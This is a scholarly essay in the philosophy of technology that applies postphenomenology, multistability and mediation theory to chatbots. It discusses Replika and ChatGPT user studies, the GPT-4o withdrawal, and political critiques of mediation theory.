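Even if a language model interprets nothing, the model and the user jointly shape what a reply means, at least in the sense that the model limits what the user can find in the reply.

Hongladarom and van der Vaeren think ChatGPT can entrench particular ways of describing the world, such as the English preference for short sentences, which not all languages share. They doubt that this could make language uniform everywhere, because there are many models and people also talk to one another. The point about people talking to one another still holds, but the number of models looks like a weaker reason since van Nuenen found that models from three companies push personal stories in the same direction.

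### Text without a hidden original

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel reject the contrast between what a system appears to do and what it really does, which they argue every side of the dispute relies on. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said that the public saw ChatGPT as revolutionary but that it wasn't. Bender thinks it mimics language, and Lemoine thought he had found a mind. The contrast goes back to Plato, whose prisoners in a cave mistake shadows for things. By this standard, Hongladarom and van der Vaeren are still in the old debate, since they too want to know what the model itself is doing.

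Coeckelbergh and Gunkel propose dropping the contrast. They argue that a chatbot produces text, not an illusion of text, and that the user, the developers, the software and language itself all contribute to it. Human authors never had full control over meaning either, because the language they write in shapes what they can think and say.

They support this with a view of language from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure and the philosopher Jacques Derrida, in which words get their meaning more from their differences from other words than from pointing at things. Looking up a word in a dictionary leads to other words, and looking those up eventually leads back to words already looked up. If meaning works like this, a system that has learned how words relate to one another needs nothing more to produce meaningful text.

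This explains well why people can read a model's output at all. But the dictionary is an awkward example, because it is useless to someone who doesn't already know some of the words, as the passage they quote from the media scholar Jay David Bolter shows. Bender could say this is her point, since people learn their first words among things and other people, and only then can the dictionary help them.

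Coeckelbergh and Gunkel also face the charge of relativism. They reply that standards of truth and meaning exist, but that people have to work them out together and keep renewing them. They don't deny that there are things in the world to talk about, so the tenant can still ask whether the surveyor wrote what the summary attributes to the report. But they give up the search for a hidden understanding that would make the summary genuine.

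That works for a summary, but less well for the message about the wedding. The friend may not care whether the chatbot understood the word "sorry", but she cares whether the man is sorry or only appears to be, even if the contrast between real and apparent feeling makes no sense for the software.

### The supposed human original

So far both sides have measured the model against a human reader. Pavanini (2024), in *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*, argues that mediation theory's account of the human is wrong. Ihde and Verbeek hold in general that people and technologies shape each other, but when they discuss particular cases, they assume a purely human core that technology shapes only later.

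Pavanini's main example is Verbeek's claim that implants and antidepressants merge with their users in an unprecedented way. Pavanini objects that Verbeek elsewhere wants to keep person and technology distinct as a method for describing experience. Pavanini also objects that Verbeek never explains why an antidepressant alters the body in a way that a herbal infusion doesn't. The claim that this merging is new also makes sense only if something in people was free of technology until recently.

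Pavanini finds the same assumption in Ihde, who imagined people living without technology in a sheltered garden and eating fish and nuts. Pavanini asks how they caught the fish and cracked the nuts. The oldest known stone tools, from Kenya, date from about 3.3 million years ago, roughly half a million years before the earliest known members of the genus *Homo*. Following the philosophers Bernard Stiegler and Peter Sloterdijk, Pavanini argues that tools changed the conditions in which human ancestors survived, and so favoured bodies and brains suited to using tools. People have therefore been partly technological for as long as they have existed.

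The reading of Verbeek is a little harsh. In the passage Pavanini quotes, Verbeek writes that intentionality "used to be one of these concepts" reserved for humans, and he may only be describing how philosophers used the word. But the same passage also says that technology has "started to interfere explicitly with the nature of human beings", and "started" suggests that human nature was previously untouched by technology.

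If Pavanini is right, no human mind is unaided, so it is misleading to ask whether a model interprets as an unaided mind does. The surveyor, for example, worked with written language and probably with a moisture meter and a standard form. Cabitza and Colombo similarly object to comparing a person who has all the resources of a society with a model stripped of everything around it. A fairer comparison would be between the surveyor with instruments and colleagues and the model with its sources and the people who check it.

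However, Pavanini's argument does not show that models interpret. A technology can help shape a human trait without having that trait itself, as stone tools may have done with the human hand.

### What holds on either view

A generated summary selects, orders and words its material before anyone reads it, so the tenant gets one reading of the report instead of the several she might have considered had she read it herself. Searle could accept this as readily as Hongladarom and van der Vaeren could, and so could anyone who follows the sociologist Elena Esposito. Nieto's *Large Language Models, and the Humanization of Nature through Artificial Communication* applies Esposito's idea of "artificial communication" to language models. On this account, models take part in communication and process information statistically, without understanding it. The researchers who measured changes to stories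 and essays compared texts, so their results don't depend on machine understanding either.

Wellner (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Need to Redefine Human Traits*, expresses the loss by reversing Ihde's arrow so that it points from the technology to the person: I ← technology–world. Wellner calls this relation "relegation" because human intentionality is demoted. The system imposes meaning on people who used to produce it freely, as when bots repeat a false story until it shapes how readers imagine the world. "Imposes" is too strong for the tenant, who doubted the summary and opened the report, and Wellner adds that people still produce meaning from what such systems give them. The reversed arrow fits better when people don't check what the system tells them.

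How easily people can check a model's output also depends on the system around the model. Cabitza and Colombo imagine two doctors who use the same model. One consults it alone. The other's system retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, keeps them visibly separate from the model's synthesis, shows where the sources conflict, and requires the doctor to verify and sign each claim before it enters the patient's record. They have not tested this in a trial, but the second doctor plainly has more chances to catch a mistake, regardless of what the model understands.

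The label "hermeneutic agent" depends on whether a language model interprets what it mediates. So do the claim that models have a lifeworld of their own and the proposal to rethink interpretation as something that machines also do.

People can worry about what chatbots do to human speech without considering them communicative agents. In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti denies that chatbots are communicative agents in the sense used by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. They adapt to what users type, but they don't reflect on the norms they follow and change course as a result. Monti still holds that chatbots affect the communicative agency of the people who talk to them.

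Kudina and de Boer (2024), in *Large language models, politics, and the functionalization of language*, develop a similar worry about politics. Debates about chatbots and democracy usually focus on misinformation, which makes it harder for people to judge what they are told. Kudina and de Boer think that language models also affect people's ability to engage critically and act together, and they call the loss of this ability political de-skilling. They draw on the political thinker Hannah Arendt's distinction between speech and language. For Arendt, people who speak in public not only convey information but also show one another who they are, and may begin something together. When language becomes a mere function, it gets a job done but no longer does these other things.

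This might happen in the tenant's block. Suppose twenty households there have damp, and each asks a chatbot for a letter to the landlord. The landlord gets twenty excellent letters, but no one has had to knock on a neighbour's door, argue about what to demand or speak at a meeting, and next year the tenants may be no better at doing these things. *Can and Should Language Models Act Politically?* (Ohly, 2024) uses Arendt's theory to assess the fear that people will cede political action to AI. De-skilling would make handing over political action harder to reverse, because people who had stopped acting together might have forgotten how.

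A chatbot could also have the opposite effect. A tenant who has never dared to complain may write her first letter with its help and then come to the meeting. Kudina and de Boer do not think the loss is inevitable. They also draw on the French philosopher Michel Foucault's idea of counter-conduct, the ways people refuse to be led as others want. They suggest responding with parrhesia, the ancient Greek practice of speaking frankly at some risk to oneself. A chatbot can help the tenant prepare what to say, but she still takes the risk of annoying her landlord when she says it.

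Their case is philosophical. The essays were more often neutral when a chatbot wrote much of the text, but this supports the case only indirectly, because it shows what people handed in, not what they could do unaided. A more direct test would have some groups of residents prepare several meetings with a chatbot and others without, then have all of them hold a meeting without one. If the two sets of groups argued and organised equally well, the claim of de-skilling would be much weaker.

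## How one system acquires several uses and meanings

The same chatbot might lead one tenant to write to the landlord alone and give another the confidence to attend a tenants' meeting. Ihde called the capacity behind such differences multistability. One technology can settle into several uses and meanings, but not into every possible one. Sociologists use a related term, interpretive flexibility, for the early years in which groups understand a new technology differently, but multistability can last as long as people use the technology.

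### Benches, hammers and the designer fallacy

Cities put up benches for people to sit on. Cyclists also prop their bikes against them, joggers use them to stretch, and people with nowhere else to go sleep on them. In *Designs against the Homeless*, Robert Rosenberger calls sitting the bench's dominant stability and sleeping an alternative one. Whether people sleep on a bench depends on its surroundings as well as its shape, because a person is sometimes safer in view of passers-by than alone at the edge of the city. Some benches now have dividers between the seats, which make it hard to lie down.

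In *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination*, Ihde (2008) used the term "designer fallacy" for the belief that designers can build a technology's purposes and uses into it. The term echoes the "intentional fallacy" of literary criticism, the mistake of supposing that a text means exactly what its author meant by it. A hammer's shape suits it to driving nails, but its owner can also use it to hold papers down or to kill someone. Hardly any designer commits the fallacy in this simple form, and most technologies do have a dominant use that their makers intended. The more interesting claim is that designers can make a use easy or awkward, as seat dividers do, but have far less control over which other uses people take up.

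McCormack, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Poet*, describe a device they built that gives a language model four uses. People arrange magnetic words into a short poem, and the model answers in poetic text on a small screen. Four special markers set whether the model interprets the poem, writes a variant of it, suggests an idea or draws an analogy. In early tests people liked having this control, but they often could not see how the reply related to their poem, and they found the modes hard to tell apart.

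### Versatility, affordance and the limits on use

Multistability depends on how people settle into using and understanding a thing, so even an object with a single function can have it. It differs from versatility, which depends on how many jobs a thing can do. A penknife is versatile because its maker gave it a blade, a corkscrew and a screwdriver. *Explaining multistability* (De Boer, 2021) recalls one of Ihde's examples of multistability, the sardine cans that Australian gold prospectors left behind in New Guinea in the 1930s. Local people began to wear them on their foreheads as ornaments.

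A use also needs habits and expectations to become stable. Someone who asks a chatbot for a single limerick learns that it is versatile. She has a stable use for it if she goes over her day with it every evening and knows how to begin and what sort of reply to expect.

The psychologist James Gibson used "affordance" for what an environment offers a particular animal. A desk affords an adult a place to write and a small child a place to hide. An affordance is a possible action for a particular person, whereas multistability belongs to a technology across all the people and practices that use it. De Boer uses affordances to explain multistability. Postphenomenologists have described many stable uses of objects, from glass bottles to microscopes, but have seldom asked why people settle on so few of the possible uses.

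Part of the answer is physical, since nobody can boil water with a table. But physical limits don't explain why two professors rarely fence on a seminar table, which they could do. According to de Boer, skilled people notice the affordances that help them do well by the standards of their practice. A hammer looks like a tool for building a table in a carpentry class and like a weapon in a fighting club. Even Latour's speed bump depends on such standards. Alberto Romele, whom de Boer cites, observes that drivers could get out and remove the bump if law and custom did not stop them.

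Norms are a weaker limit than physical structure, though, because they make a use less likely without ruling it out. De Boer also cites interviews in which students with laptops in class described ending up on websites they knew would distract them, without feeling they had chosen to go there. A chatbot has few physical limits, because so much of human life can take place in text, so habits and norms have more influence on what it becomes. This should make it unusually easy for people to use a chatbot in ways its makers did not plan, even though a chatbot, unlike a bench, can explain its purpose when asked.

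### Making a technology one's own

A use becomes stable through appropriation, the process in which people interpret a technology and fit it into their lives. Sociologists who study how households "tame" new devices usually say this starts when someone buys the device and takes it home. Kudina (2023), in *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*, places the start earlier, because people often make up their minds about a technology from promises, warnings and videos before they can touch it. Kudina calls this projective appropriation, as distinct from the practical appropriation that comes with use. In early 2015, for example, only a few people, mostly in the United States, had Google's smart glasses, but one satirical video about how not to wear them drew 2,064 comments on YouTube. Kudina closely studied 96 comments about uses of the glasses, most of them presumably by people who had never tried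 them on.

To explain what happens next, Kudina combines the "hermeneutic circle" of the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer with Ihde's formulas. In Gadamer's circle, a reader comes to a text with prejudgements, reading corrects some of them, and the corrected ones guide the next reading. The circle leaves out the devices through which people often experience the world. Ihde's formulas include the device, but most of their arrows run from the person to the world, and they don't show how the result changes the person. Verbeek held that people and technologies shape each other, but did not explain how this change in the person happens.

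Kudina's own model, which first appeared in *Alexa, who am I?* (2021), is a lemniscate, a figure of eight on its side. The person is at one end, the world is at the other, and the technology is at the crossing, so every pass between person and world, in either direction, goes through the technology.

Suppose a woman buys a smart speaker. She may already expect convenience, eavesdropping or both. To hear the news she has to say the wake word, name a station and speak clearly, so she adapts to the device before she hears anything. The speaker uses her location and stored settings to find a bulletin, which it delivers in a manner the company chose and in a voice that is often female unless she changes it. She has learned something about the world, but her idea of the speaker has also changed, and perhaps her idea of herself. Kudina cites research in which people who spoke English as a second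 language took a voice assistant's mistakes for faults in their own English and planned their sentences accordingly. The woman's next request starts from these revised ideas. Any of these meanings can change again. For example, parents who liked the speaker for bedtime stories may take it out of the child's room after a news report about privacy.

So far the model describes one person, and Kudina leaves open whether it also fits wider social and political life. Extending it seems natural, because what the parents tell their friends shapes what the friends expect from a speaker they have never used. The meaning one person has settled on can therefore be where the next person starts. A researcher would have to follow a meaning from one person to another to show this.

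The model also has a weakness when applied to an individual. Kudina writes that appropriation "never fails", because someone who refuses a technology has made sense of it too. A sceptic could reply that the lemniscate therefore rules nothing out. But it does give reason to expect that regular users will describe uses they had not planned, and that how they have made sense of one device will affect how they approach the next.

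### The assistant and the companion

OpenAI presents ChatGPT mainly as an assistant and cautions against emotional reliance on it. The makers of Replika, a chatbot launched in 2017, market it as a companion. Users choose its name, appearance and role, such as friend or romantic partner. If designers could build a purpose into a program, heavy users of either chatbot should mostly use it as its makers intended.

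Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 101 users of each chatbot and interviewed 15 from each group. All had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Survey respondents ranked sixteen roles the chatbot might have for them. The table gives average ranks for six of these, with 16 as the highest possible rank.

| Role | ChatGPT users | Replika users |
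|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| Adviser | 12.9 | 10.6 |
| Therapist | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Friend | 7.2 | 13.0 |
| Human | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| Partner | 2.7 | 10.0 |

Design clearly matters, since ChatGPT users ranked the assistant first and Replika users ranked the friend first, as the companies would have wished. But the adviser ranked third among ChatGPT users and second among Replika users, and an adviser can be an assistant or a companion. In the interviews, 13 of the 15 ChatGPT users treated it mainly as a productivity tool or personal assistant, and 14 of the 15 Replika users mainly sought companionship. Yet about a third of the ChatGPT users had also confided in it or used it as a counsellor, and about half of the Replika users also gave theirs practical jobs, such as help with writing. One woman kept two Replikas, a friend and a mentor, and asked the mentor for advice about her relationship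 with the friend.

Some of these accounts fit the lemniscate well. A man of 37 began asking ChatGPT for general medical advice after doctors diagnosed a chronic condition in his son. Over time, he also confided in it and looked to it for emotional support. Another man, who was divorced and suspected that he was autistic, said that he thought the way AI does, honestly and without social masks. He stopped looking for human dates after he started using Replika. He may have seen himself this way for years, but with the program he at least had something new to compare himself with.

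The interviews also show the limits of these relationships. A 52-year-old man described himself as "married" to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with it. He took it for walks in the park on his phone, but he missed holding hands. He could settle into something like a marriage, but no habit or norm could give the chatbot a hand to hold. Many users who felt deeply attached to their chatbots still hesitated to call them persons, a pattern that Manoli and colleagues call "bounded personhood".

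The survey provides some support for the idea that people carry the meaning they settle on in one encounter into the next. The more rights people thought their own chatbot should have, the more they favoured rights for AI in general. The correlation was 0.78 among ChatGPT users and 0.72 among Replika users after Manoli and colleagues controlled for AI literacy and general attitudes to technology. However, people who already favoured rights for AI could also have extended them to their own chatbot.

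A single survey cannot settle that, and this one covered only heavy users, some of them from online groups devoted to one of the two chatbots. Participants had also chosen their own chatbot. The two groups were similar in most personality traits, but Replika users reported more depression and had lower incomes and less education. The difference in roles may therefore come partly from differences between the users rather than the chatbots.

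### What people ask ChatGPT for

OpenAI's own records cover far more people. In September 2025, its economists and David Deming of Harvard published an analysis of these records. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* says the analysis drew on 1.5 million conversations, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that three topics made up nearly 80 per cent of conversations. The news summary *What ChatGPT Users Want* gives the shares as 28.3 per cent for practical guidance, 28.1 per cent for writing and 21.3 per cent for seeking information. Programming and self-expression both had small shares. At work, people mostly wanted help with writing, and usually asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or rework a text they already had.

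By this count ChatGPT has no single dominant use, as a bench does, because its three leading topics are within seven points of one another. The balance between work and other uses also shifted quickly. In June 2024 about half of all messages concerned work. Work messages had more than tripled by July 2025, but other messages had grown about eightfold, so about 73 per cent of messages were probably unrelated to work.

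These records are better evidence of versatility than of multistability. When the father asked about his son's condition, a classifier would probably have filed his message under guidance or information, whether he wanted a fact or someone to talk to. This may help explain why the records appear to conflict with earlier studies cited by Manoli and colleagues, in which around a fifth of ChatGPT users turned to it as a social and emotional companion. Those studies counted people, while Chatterji and colleagues counted conversations by topic. A person who confides in ChatGPT once a week and asks it for recipes every day would add little to the share of conversations classified as self-expression.

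The number of stabilities also depends on what a researcher holds constant. The philosopher Kyle Whyte, whose argument de Boer discusses, calls this the pivot. If the pivot is ChatGPT, a researcher who compares its users finds that it serves as an assistant, a tutor and a confidant. If the pivot is the role of adviser, ChatGPT and Replika are two variants of that role. Both counts are correct, but a claim that a chatbot has "many uses" means little unless it specifies the pivot.

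OpenAI's figures cover only chatbot conversations up to July 2025, so they are of little use for understanding the agents to which people were handing whole tasks by late 2026. Someone who delegates a day's work in one sentence sends fewer messages than someone who spends ten minutes asking about a recipe, so the share of messages would be a poor measure of what agents mean to their users.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

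In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Manoli and colleagues recount that users complained so widely that the company temporarily restored it and tried to make its newer model, GPT-5, "warmer and friendlier". The product's name and chat window had stayed the same, but these users had evidently made GPT-4o's way of replying part of their lives, and the newer model did not replace it.

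Multistability explains the protest better than versatility does, because a stable use includes the habits and expectations that a person has built up. A user could therefore object even if the new model did every job the old one did. Someone who confided in GPT-4o every evening had learned how it would answer. With GPT-5 she had to start again, and her old expectations made the new model seem cold.

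OpenAI's caution about emotional reliance had not prevented this attachment, as Ihde would have predicted. But unlike the maker of a hammer, the company could take the model back after people had made it their own. Users had some power too, because their complaints changed what the company offered. The meaning they had given to one model therefore influenced the design of the next.

The protest does not show how many people were attached to GPT-4o, since even a tiny fraction of 700 million weekly users could produce a large number of complaints. It also does not show what each person missed. One may have missed a confidant, and another a style of drafting that suited her work.

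### When the technology keeps changing

Classic accounts of multistability take for granted that objects such as benches and sardine cans stay much the same while people find new uses for them. In these accounts, the possible uses are already in the object before anyone takes them up. Rost argues that this no longer holds when a person and a language model develop a use together as they interact, as with the garden slider, and calls the result generative multistability.

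One might object that the model could always have produced such a slider, so the use was already there to be found. A piano, likewise, sounds different with every piece but remains the same instrument. The objection seems right about prompts, since the model stays the same from one request to the next and its users can learn, at least in part, how it tends to respond.

Stored memory changes a chatbot for longer, though users have some control over it. A 50-year-old woman who had fallen in love with her Replika asked whether it should recommend that she delete the app if it loved her unconditionally. It replied that it wanted to go on vacation for a week or two. Heartbroken, she begged for forgiveness, then erased the conversation from its memory. The chatbot forgot the quarrel more completely than a human partner could have, but she still remembered it.

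A new release is harder on users because the company decides what changes and when. Kudina's model allows for this, since a change in the person, the technology or the surrounding world starts a new round of interpretation. But the model has no test for whether a changed system is still the same technology. Many of the people who protested in August 2025 would probably have said it was not, although their accounts still listed it as ChatGPT.

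The answer also affects how to interpret the usage figures. Between June 2024 and July 2025, OpenAI changed the models behind ChatGPT more than once, and many new people began to use it. The growing share of messages unrelated to work could mean that people found new uses for a familiar system, that newer models were better at such requests, or that the new users wanted different things. Separating these explanations would require at least comparing the same people's requests before and after a release.

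## Whether a theory of individual use can explain social power

When people protested the loss of GPT-4o in August 2025, only OpenAI could restore it. The company owned the model, set the price and decided which model people got when they opened ChatGPT. Mediation theory starts from one person using one device. Ihde's formulas leave out ownership, prices, default settings and law, which also affect how a technology spreads through a society.

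### The charge of a political deficit

Kaplan (2009), in *What things still don't do*, praised Verbeek's book *What Things Do* for explaining how technology shapes experience, but faulted it for neither analysing the conditions in which people produce things nor criticising the social and political setting in which they design and use them. Kaplan also thought Verbeek undervalued liberal political theory as a way of judging technology.

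A critic can accept everything Verbeek wrote about use and still object that a theory describing only use would miss a company's power over its users until the company exercised it. Two women might confide in the same language model every evening, one through a company's app and the other through a copy on her own computer. Their conversations may feel alike, so a description of their experience would be the same. But the company can raise the first woman's price, change her model or close her account, and it can do none of these things to the second.

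Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher in the Marxist tradition of the Frankfurt School, looks for power in design. He calls the values taken for granted in a design its technical code. Before sloping kerbs became standard, pavements were designed as if disability were each disabled person's private problem, and people who could walk had little reason to notice. A phenomenologist can describe how a high kerb stops a wheelchair, but explaining why cities built so many of them, and why they later changed the standard, takes a history of campaigns and laws. In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg argues that capitalism is a structure that affects who can gain power in the first place, and that techniques and alliances alone cannot explain it. He is criticising Latour there, but the objection also applies to Verbeek, who built on Latour's work.

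The school's choice of examples may add to the problem. Ritter considers several ways postphenomenologists could decide what to study. They could choose the newest technologies, but newness doesn't indicate importance. They could choose those that change experience most, but nobody can identify these before studying them. Or they could follow society's needs, but some groups have far less chance than others to say what those are. Ritter also quotes the philosopher Pieter Lemmens, who accuses the school of a "myopic fascination" with the latest products and of never questioning the "consumer-subject" who uses them. The word "consumer" fits someone who buys a smart speaker for her kitchen, but not someone who has to use one at work.

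Some postphenomenologists accept part of the charge. Rosenberger (2024), in *The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology*, grants that postphenomenology does not itself explain democracy, rights or capitalism, and recommends combining it with theories that do. Gertz (2020), in *Democratic Potentialities and Toxic Actualities*, argues that Feenberg's theory also needs postphenomenology, because it helps people see the political potential of a technology such as the internet but cannot explain on its own what that technology actually does to politics.

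### Heidegger's general question

Kaplan and Feenberg want mediation theorists to pay more attention to society, whereas *Beyond the means?* (2025) argues that these theorists gave up too much of Heidegger. Ihde and Verbeek stopped asking about the essence of modern technology but still wanted to judge what technologies do. The paper argues that their normative aims still depend on the question they dropped. It concludes that their concept of mediation shows the continuing appeal of instrumentalism rather than offering an alternative to it.

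Verbeek advises designers to anticipate how a device will shape its users and to aim for the better effect. A designer who makes a chatbot gentler so that people feel calmer is using it as a means to an end, and is treating the user's mood as one more thing to adjust. A design ethics that manages users for their own good could therefore be an example of what Heidegger warned about, the treatment of people as stock.

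The objection is weaker against mediation theory when the theory is used only to describe use, since one can describe what a scan shows expectant parents without recommending that anyone manage them. Heidegger's question also helps little with ownership or default settings. By its standard, an AI assistant that staff had voted for would be much like one that their managers had imposed, because both turn work into something to optimise. Judging which arrangement was fairer would require another theory.

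### Power without an outside

In *Resistance is futile*, Verbeek (2013) draws on Foucault to answer Feenberg. Feenberg's model sets oppression against liberation, as if power threatened people from outside. In Verbeek's reading, Foucault's late work treats power as a network of relations in which people become who they are. Foucault's best-known example is Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison with a central watchtower. The prisoners never know whether anyone is watching, so they begin to watch themselves. The tower restrains them and also shapes the kind of people they become. This view of power fits mediation theory well, because co-constitution is much the same idea applied to devices.

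If power makes people who they are, they cannot criticize it from outside. *Designing the Public Sphere* (Verbeek, 2015) compares opposing technology to opposing gravity or language. Verbeek argues that critics should work from within, asking what has shaped them and whether it could be different, and wants ethicists to "accompany" technologies as they develop instead of guarding a border against them. Verbeek adds that some mediations are worse than others and that people can have grounds to reject a technology.

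The comparison with gravity works for technology in general, because nobody lives without technology. It does not work for a particular product, because someone owns the product, charges for it and decides to install it. Marxist critics make a related point about Verbeek's use of Foucault. Foucault described how prisons, schools and factories made people docile and useful, and the factory owner profited from this usefulness. Verbeek keeps the idea that power shapes people but says little about whose purposes it serves. His forms of resistance are using a device deliberately, finding another use for it and taking part in its design. These also best suit people who own the device, since an employee may not be free to do any of them.

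### From individuals to groups

Feenberg's remedy was to change "human" to "humans" in the school's formulas. Dameski, Spahn and colleagues (2024), in *System-Phenomenology*, welcome the attention to politics but think it skips a level between the individual and society as a whole. They say this level includes crowds, whose members do the same thing in the same place without thinking of themselves as "we", and groups, whose members intend to act together.

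Dameski and colleagues draw a triangle with the individual, the collective and the object at its corners. Technology mediates all three sides, and influence runs both ways along each. Influence can also travel round the triangle, as when someone joins a group, the group changes a technology, and the changed technology then affects that person. They apply the scheme to passengers getting on and off trains. They use sensor data from stations because some patterns recur whoever the passengers are, and a description of one passenger's experience could not explain those patterns.

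Dameski and colleagues also use the example of smoking at Dutch stations, which was once allowed anywhere, then only in marked spots, and finally not at all. They attribute these changes to pressure from one lobby and then from a presumably stronger one. Their triangle doesn't explain what made the second lobby stronger, because it places smokers, lobbyists and the railway company all at the corner for collectives. It doesn't distinguish a crowd's power to block a platform by its numbers from a railway company's power to close the platform because it runs the station. Adding groups improves mediation theory, but it does not yet explain why one group can make rules for another.

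### The black-box argument

In *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, Longo and Kudina (2026) reply more boldly that one person's use of a technology was never purely individual.

They begin with the common description of AI as a "black box", a device whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot. Part of this opacity comes from how machine learning works, since a system finds patterns among more variables than anyone can picture. Campaigners for transparency often conclude that the public has to see inside such systems before it can hold anyone to account for them. Longo and Kudina reconstruct the reasoning as two premises and a conclusion:

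1. What matters politically about an algorithm is hidden inside it, for example in its code or training data.
2. Users cannot reach the inside, because the algorithm is a separate thing that acts on them from outside.
3. Therefore users are politically alienated.

Longo and Kudina reject the premise about hidden political meaning as a category mistake, a term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Ryle imagined a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks to see the university, as if it were one more building. Longo and Kudina think people who look for political meaning in source code make a similar mistake, because how a system works and what is at stake in it are different questions. A company could publish its code and the public could still learn nothing from it. People can also understand a system politically without seeing its code. Ride-hailing drivers, for example,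 have worked out tactics for gaming Uber's surge pricing.

They replace this premise with Arendt's view that political meaning arises when many people see and judge a world they share. In her account, a person who judges something also imagines how it would look to others, so even a private judgement has a public side. Objects and records matter because they preserve fleeting words and deeds for others to judge.

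Longo and Kudina argue against the premise that the algorithm acts from outside. They use Kudina's lemniscate, a figure of eight in which person, technology and world keep changing one another's meaning. Users adjust to an algorithm while the algorithm adapts to what they do. Each user also brings a history and a tradition shared with others. On this account, critics who accuse mediation theory of studying a solitary user are attributing their own assumption to it.

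The argument from Ryle shows that seeing the code is neither necessary nor sufficient for political judgement, but politically important facts may still be hidden. Drivers who can game surge pricing would still need the company's records to find out whether it pays two of them differently for the same trip. Longo and Kudina leave room for this, since they want regulators to supplement audits of models and data with studies of how people use AI.

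Users and an algorithm may influence each other continually, but most users still cannot see how the algorithm works. The influence can also be very unequal. For example, a user adapts to a chatbot by rephrasing her question, while the company that runs it can retrain the model for everyone.

### Asking a chatbot for a self-portrait

Longo and Kudina test their account on people who ask a chatbot to describe them based on their past conversations, and trace four movements that take a private feeling towards a shared standard.

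In the first stage, called affective appropriation, users enjoy feeling seen. Faith Jeremiah, a researcher who studied her own work with GPT-4, compared the experience to confiding in someone who does not judge. Users hardly notice the software at this stage because its flattering picture of them seems to confirm what they already believe about themselves.

Friction arises when the portrait is wrong or could fit anyone. The blogger Adam Chandler received a description of an eloquent, reflective person that he said "sounded like me without being about me". Eric Hal Schwartz, who asked ChatGPT for an image of his life, first had to tell it that he was a writer and not a photographer. In such cases the user's attention shifts to the software itself, and the user has to explain what it got wrong.

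Some people share the descriptions ChatGPT writes of them. In a Reddit thread about these descriptions, one participant joked that "empathetic, thoughtful, occasionally self-critical" was basically everyone on Reddit. Another suggested that they might all be the same person. Participants in a poetry therapy study similarly wrote verses with ChatGPT and then discussed them as a group.

Over time, these exchanges become habits, a process Longo and Kudina call sedimentation. Users learn what to ask and what tone to expect, and developers retrain the models. People also come to share an idea of what a good self-description sounds like. Longo and Kudina cite a report that students increasingly have ChatGPT write their personal statements. If enough applicants do this, admissions staff may begin to expect the same polish from applicants who write unaided.

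The evidence for all this is a set of published anecdotes, including a blog post, several pieces of journalism, a Reddit thread, a researcher's study of her own writing and an account of therapy sessions. These show that each of the first three movements happens to some people, but none of them follows one person through all four. The selection also favours the conclusion, because it draws on people who made their portraits public and misses anyone who felt flattered and closed the window.

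The claim about shared standards has the least support, because it needs evidence collected over time. Even if personal statements did become more alike, public discussion might not be the reason. If the models' styles shifted in the same direction, the statements could converge even if applicants never showed them to each other or to friends. Researchers could compare applicants who discussed their drafts with applicants who worked alone with a chatbot. If both groups' statements converged equally, public discussion would have added nothing to the convergence.

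Longo and Kudina answer the complaint that mediation theory studies isolated individuals, because a person who asks for a portrait already draws on words and ideals that others share. Their answer to Kaplan and Feenberg's complaint about ownership and control is weaker, because people on Reddit can laugh at ChatGPT's portraits but do not decide how ChatGPT makes them. Longo and Kudina call the politics in their case "compositional" rather than antagonistic, meaning that people together shape the standards by which they judge one another. But many political disputes are antagonistic, including those between people who give orders and people who have to follow them.

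### An assistant for all staff

Suppose an insurance company switches on an AI assistant for all 4,000 of its staff. Their email program now shows a summary above every long message and a draft reply below it. A claims handler can turn both off, but the setting is three menus deep, and her manager gets a weekly report on who uses the assistant.

Mediation theory explains much of what happens to the claims handler that week. She reads the summary first, so she sees a customer's four paragraphs about a burst pipe as a date, a sum and a request. The customer's distress, which sometimes helped her understand the claim, is now further down the screen, where she often doesn't look. The weekly report works like Bentham's watchtower. Nobody tells her to accept the drafts, but because she knows she may be watched, she begins to accept some that she would once have rewritten.

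The default setting also changes what it means to refuse. Rosenberger describes a similar effect in North American schools, where pupils commonly dissect a preserved frog in biology lessons. Because dissection is the normal lesson, a computer simulation counts as an alternative, and a pupil who refuses to dissect becomes a conscientious objector. Campaigners have pushed for laws that let pupils choose, but Rosenberger argues that offering the choice still leaves dissection as the ideal. In the insurance office, a handler who still writes her own replies on Monday is doing what was simply her job on Friday, but now she is opting out and may feel that she needs a reason.

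Longo and Kudina's four movements could describe the following months. The staff enjoy the assistant's drafts, then find one that promises a payment the policy excludes. They swap stories about the assistant at lunch, and by the summer a two-line reply without a greeting looks rude. Nobody ordered this change in manners, and an economist who counted only licences and working hours would miss it.

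But none of this explains why the company installed the assistant. The supplier may have bundled it with the email program at a price no rival could match, or managers may hope to process the same number of claims with fewer people. Mediation theory also cannot predict who will benefit from any time saved. The handler might go home earlier, take on more claims or lose her job, and until someone told her which, the summaries would look the same to her. These outcomes depend on prices, contracts and bargaining power, which economists study. Lawyers and political scientists can examine whether managers needed anyone's consent and who could make them reverse the decision.

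Two comparisons would help to separate these explanations. In the first, two similar insurers install the same assistant, but only one has an agreement that lets staff representatives veto monitoring. If that company drops the weekly report and the other keeps it, the assistant's design cannot explain the difference. In the second, two insurers have the same supplier, price and staff agreement, but one puts the summary above the message and the other hides the summary behind a button. If handlers who see the summary first miss more of what customers wrote, neither the price nor the agreement can explain that.

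By Monday evening the company could report that all 4,000 staff had the assistant, but this would show only that managers had bought and installed it. The number of drafts that staff accepted would be more informative, although it would not separate people who accepted them for convenience from those who did so because of the weekly report.

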